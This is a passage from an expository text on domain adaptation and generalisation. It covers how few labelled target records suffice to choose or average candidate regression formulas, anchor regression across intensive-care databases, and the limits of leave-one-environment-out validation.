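The causes and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. At the target, the means of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $\eta_3$ are higher by $u$, while $X_4$ responds to the disease as before. The table gives the target risk of formulas fitted to unlimited source data.

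| Inputs used | $u = 0$ | $u = 1$ | $u = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |
| Both causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and $X_4$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The formula with all four inputs is $(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)/3$, so the shift in $\eta_3$ moves its predictions by $u/3$ and its risk is $1/3 + u^2/9$. This formula is the best choice until $u$ reaches about 1.22, after which the best one uses only the two causes and the stable symptom.

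Now suppose the source data come from two environments that differ only in the mean of $X_1$. All eight sets that contain $X_1$ look invariant. Invariant causal prediction reports their intersection, which is $X_1$ alone, the worst choice in the table. IRM and group DRO return the formula with all four inputs. The source data can't show that $X_3$ will shift and $X_4$ will not, but outcomes from the target can. In simulations by Kostin and colleagues, four labelled target observations were too few to rule out the unstable formulas at intermediate shifts. With eight, the risk was much closer to that of the best candidate.

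### How far apart the candidates must be

The *risk margin* $\Delta$ of a candidate is its risk at the target minus the best candidate's risk there. In the example, the risks of the four-input formula and the one without $X_3$ differ by 0.83 at $u = 3$ but by less than 0.01 at $u = 1.2$, so large shifts make the choice easier.

Let $d$ be the number of inputs, $n_t$ the number of labelled target records and $\epsilon^*$ the best candidate's excess risk. Kostin and colleagues give a procedure whose excess risk is, with high probability and up to constants, at most

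$$\min\left\{\frac{d}{n_t},\;\; \epsilon^* + \Delta_{\max} + r\right\}$$

The first term is the usual error of a regression on the target's records alone. The procedure therefore avoids negative transfer, though only in order of magnitude, like the guarantee for multi-task regression. In the second term, $r$ is the error from having finite source data. $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest margin that the target sample is too small to detect, meaning the largest one that is at most of order

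$$\epsilon^* + \frac{\log M}{n_t} + r$$

where $M$ is the number of candidates still in play after a first screening. If all the inferior candidates have larger margins than this, $\Delta_{\max}$ is zero, and with enough source data the procedure matches the best candidate.

With 50 inputs and a desired excess risk of 0.01, a regression on target data alone needs about $50/0.01 = 5{,}000$ labelled records, ignoring constants. In the favourable case, on the order of 50 are enough, because the target sample no longer has to determine 50 coefficients precisely. A logarithmic factor in the proof raises this to about 200.

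The favourable case requires one candidate that already has an excess risk of about 0.01, target inputs that don't vary much in directions where the source inputs hardly vary, and a very large source sample. The term $r$ shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n_s}$, where $n_s$ is the number of source records, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 500,000 records. That number may be pessimistic, because the error of a nearly correct candidate shrinks faster, like $d/n_s$.

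Causal knowledge helps by shortening the list of candidate subsets. Without it, an analyst has to consider all $2^{50}$ subsets of 50 inputs, and the logarithm of that number is about 35. With 200 labelled records, the margins then have to be of order 0.17, unless the first screening removes most candidates. If causal knowledge cuts the list to eight subsets, margins of order 0.01 are enough with the same records.

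No method can do much better. Kostin and colleagues prove this for two candidates and unlimited source data by constructing two possible targets, with a different candidate better on each. With noise variance 1 and $\Delta$ at most $1/(16 n_t)$, the targets are so similar that any rule for choosing a candidate has at least a 7/16 probability of choosing the wrong one on at least one target. Blending the candidates doesn't solve the problem, since any learner still has an excess risk of at least $\Delta/8$ with some fixed probability. However, choosing the wrong candidate adds only $\Delta$ to the risk, so the loss is small when the margin is too small to detect. It is an open question whether the requirement has to grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

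### Why not simply pick the candidate with the lowest error?

The obvious approach is to test every candidate on the target records and keep the one with the lowest average error. In general, this plain form of cross-validation may need margins of order $1/\sqrt{n_t}$ instead of $1/n_t$. With 10,000 records, that is 0.01 instead of 0.0001.

Suppose formula A predicts every stay one day too long, formula B predicts every stay 1.01 days too short, and the noise variance is 1. A's expected squared error is then lower by 0.02. With 100 patients, the measured difference between their average squared errors has a standard error of 0.40, so picking the formula with the smaller measured error is little better than choosing at random. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take 40,000 patients. But the average of the two formulas is almost exactly right, so a method that can average them doesn't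 have to identify the better one.

The difficulty is that A and B make very different predictions although their risks are similar. If one candidate is nearly perfect, a competitor with only slightly higher risk must make similar predictions, so the comparison is much less noisy. Plain selection then needs margins of order $1/n_t$ too, apart from the logarithmic factor. Averaging therefore helps most when no candidate is close to perfect.

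The procedure of Kostin and colleagues combines averaging with elimination:

1. Fit a regression to the source data for every candidate set, and split the target records into two halves.
2. Fit a regression with all inputs to the first half. Drop every candidate whose predictions differ from this target fit by a mean square of more than about $d/n_t$. If no candidate is left, return the target fit.
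3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that favours those with low error. One option is *exponential weights*, proportional to $\exp(-n\hat R/\beta)$, where $\hat R$ is a candidate's average squared error on $n$ records and $\beta$ is a tuning constant. With 20 records, errors of 1.0 and 1.3 and $\beta = 2$, the weights are 95% and 5%.
4. Drop every candidate whose predictions differ from the average by a mean square of more than about $(\log M)/n_t$, with $M$ now the number of remaining candidates.
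5. Repeat the last two steps. If no more candidates drop out, return the average. If all of them would drop out, return the one closest to the average.

The second step protects against negative transfer, and its tolerance is wide because the target fit is imprecise. The fourth step can use a much tighter tolerance because the average is a more precise reference. With 50 inputs and eight candidates, the second step's tolerance is about 25 times as wide as the fourth's.

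Both tolerances also contain constants that depend on the unknown noise variance. Kostin and colleagues estimate these constants from the target data, which worked best in their experiments but may violate the theorem's conditions.

### Experiments with small target samples

The first test uses nine variables from the light tunnel and three source environments of 10,000 records each. The candidates are the sets of inputs that invariant causal prediction accepts, and the target is a new intervention that causes a strong shift. Over 50 runs, the pooled source fit had the highest error on 6,000 held-out target records, followed by anchor regression and then the fit to the intersection of the accepted sets. The new procedure had a low error with few labelled target records, and it began to outperform plain selection as the number of labelled records grew.

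In the second light-tunnel test, the task is to predict a lamp's brightness from photographs. The 21 candidates are linear formulas on features from CLIP, a pretrained image network. Kostin and colleagues fitted them by pooling, IRM and group DRO to every combination of three source environments. The three methods gave very similar formulas, all with high error at the target. Plain selection did worse than a fit to the target sample alone, even though it could have selected that fit. Only the new procedure moved successfully from the best candidate to the target fit as labels accumulated, but this result comes from only five runs.

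A list of invariant sets can be hard to obtain, as the gene-suppression data show. The task was to predict one gene from nine others, with 5 to 60 labelled cells from the most strongly shifted environment. Invariant causal prediction rejected every set of inputs, probably because many unrecorded genes influence the ten recorded ones. The researchers therefore used all 512 subsets of the nine genes as candidates, so this experiment tests how the aggregation procedure performs when it is given no causal knowledge.

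### How many local patients external data are worth

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, study the same question at a much larger scale, with 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. They predict kidney and circulatory failure and the blood values associated with them. Their method for using a few local patients is a form of partial pooling toward the external fit $\hat\beta_{\text{ext}}$:

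$$\min_\beta\;\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{target}}\big(y_i - x_i^\top\beta\big)^2 + \alpha\,\|\beta - \hat\beta_{\text{ext}}\|^2$$

The method sets $\alpha$ by cross-validation on the local patients. For boosted trees, it keeps the splits learned from the external data and updates only the predicted values at the ends of the branches.

With very few local patients, the external model does best unchanged. With more, refitting it works better, and with very many, a purely local model does best. For five of the six databases of general adult patients, a purely local model needed about 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match the external one, and the external data stopped helping at about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. For a Chinese children's hospital, a purely local model needed only about 100 patients to match the external one when predicting blood lactate or creatinine, a marker of kidney function.

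The gains from robustness were smaller. Anchor regularization lowered the squared error for creatinine by about 1% to 3% at several targets, with the right setting. In some databases, a local model would have needed about twice as many patients to match even a small reduction. At the children's hospital, where the percentage gain was largest, a local model needed fewer than 100 patients to match any of the anchor models, so a small labelled sample was more useful there than a robust method.

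### Choosing a method without target labels

Without outcomes from the target, the analyst can only test how well a method transfers between hospitals that have them. In *leave-one-environment-out validation*, one of DomainBed's selection rules, the analyst holds out each of the ten hospitals in turn, fits each candidate on the other nine, and picks the method or tuning constant with the lowest average error on the held-out hospitals. Holding out random patients from all ten hospitals would measure only how well a method predicts for hospitals already in its training data.

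If the new hospital's inputs are known, the analyst can also weight the validation errors by the ratio of target to source input density. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes this as the standard correction for validation under covariate shift. This weighting does not correct for conditional shift.

A second check is whether the estimated heterogeneity $\hat\tau^2$ falls below $s$, the threshold for merging the records. But ten hospitals give only a rough estimate. In the running example, with $\tau^2 = 0.05$, $s = 0.1$ and normally distributed slopes, $\hat\tau^2$ has a standard error of 0.07, and 21% of the time it wrongly exceeds $s$. With a hundred hospitals, this happens about 1.5% of the time.

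An average over held-out environments can hide a complete failure, so the worst environment is worth checking too. *REVELIO* (2025), which studied models that estimate how demanding a task is for the person doing it, held out one kind of task at a time. When that task was driving, the AUROC fell to 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Excess risk is a fairer measure than raw error for comparing environments, because noise levels can differ between them, as they did between the databases that Londschien and colleagues studied.

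Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether leaving out environments helps to choose better settings for image classification. Zaveri's rule first kept the 16 of 64 settings that did best on held-out images from the training environments. Among these, it chose the setting with the highest accuracy on left-out environments, minus a penalty for variation between them. Zaveri fixed the rule before looking at two new datasets with 14 target environments. Compared with ordinary validation, the rule raised accuracy by 0.097 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. Accuracy was higher in five environments and lower in nine, although the rule's chosen setting had the better leave-one-out score in all 14. The DomainBed comparison also favoured ordinary validation.

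One possible reason is that each validation fit uses one environment fewer than the final fit, so with three training environments it learns from two. Another is that the average or minimum of a few noisy scores can easily improve by luck.

### Few environments and unprecedented shifts

The number of environments also limits what an analyst can guarantee about a new one. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, turn leave-one-environment-out errors into prediction intervals. For each of $m$ hospitals, they fit a formula to the others and record the error size that, say, 90% of the held-out hospital's patients stay below. They then use the $\lceil(1-\delta)(m+1)\rceil$-th smallest of these $m$ values to widen the range of the leave-one-out predictions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the intervals cover 90% of the patients at a new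 hospital.

With ten hospitals, the highest available rank is 10, so $\delta$ cannot be smaller than 1/11. The guarantee can therefore cover at most about 91% of new hospitals, however many patients each of the ten has. Covering 95% requires 19 hospitals, and covering 99% requires 99.

Even this guarantee assumes that the new hospital is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. If it differs from the old hospitals more than any of them differ from each other, validating on left-out old hospitals gives a misleading answer. Londschien and colleagues used this kind of validation on six fairly similar databases to choose the robustness constant $\gamma$ of anchor regression. The chosen value was typically between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for hospitals like those six but too small for the most dissimilar ones.

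Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, construct a more extreme case with a yes-or-no outcome. One classifier relies on an input that is almost noise-free in both source environments and pure noise at the target. Its error rate is at most 4% in the sources and about 50% at the target, while a classifier that uses only the causes of the outcome is wrong 20% of the time in every environment. The first classifier looks far better on source data, and more source data would only confirm this.

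Unlabelled inputs from the target would reveal some shifts, but would not always show which input variables to keep. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) simulates pairs of shifts that change the inputs in exactly the same way, and finds that keeping a certain variable is better under one shift, while dropping it is better under the other if that shift is large. A method that uses only the inputs has to treat both cases alike.

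A few labelled target cases can be enough to choose between predictors when their error rates differ widely. In the example by Jalaldoust and colleagues, the causal classifier makes fewer errors than the unstable one in about 97% of samples of 20 labelled target cases.
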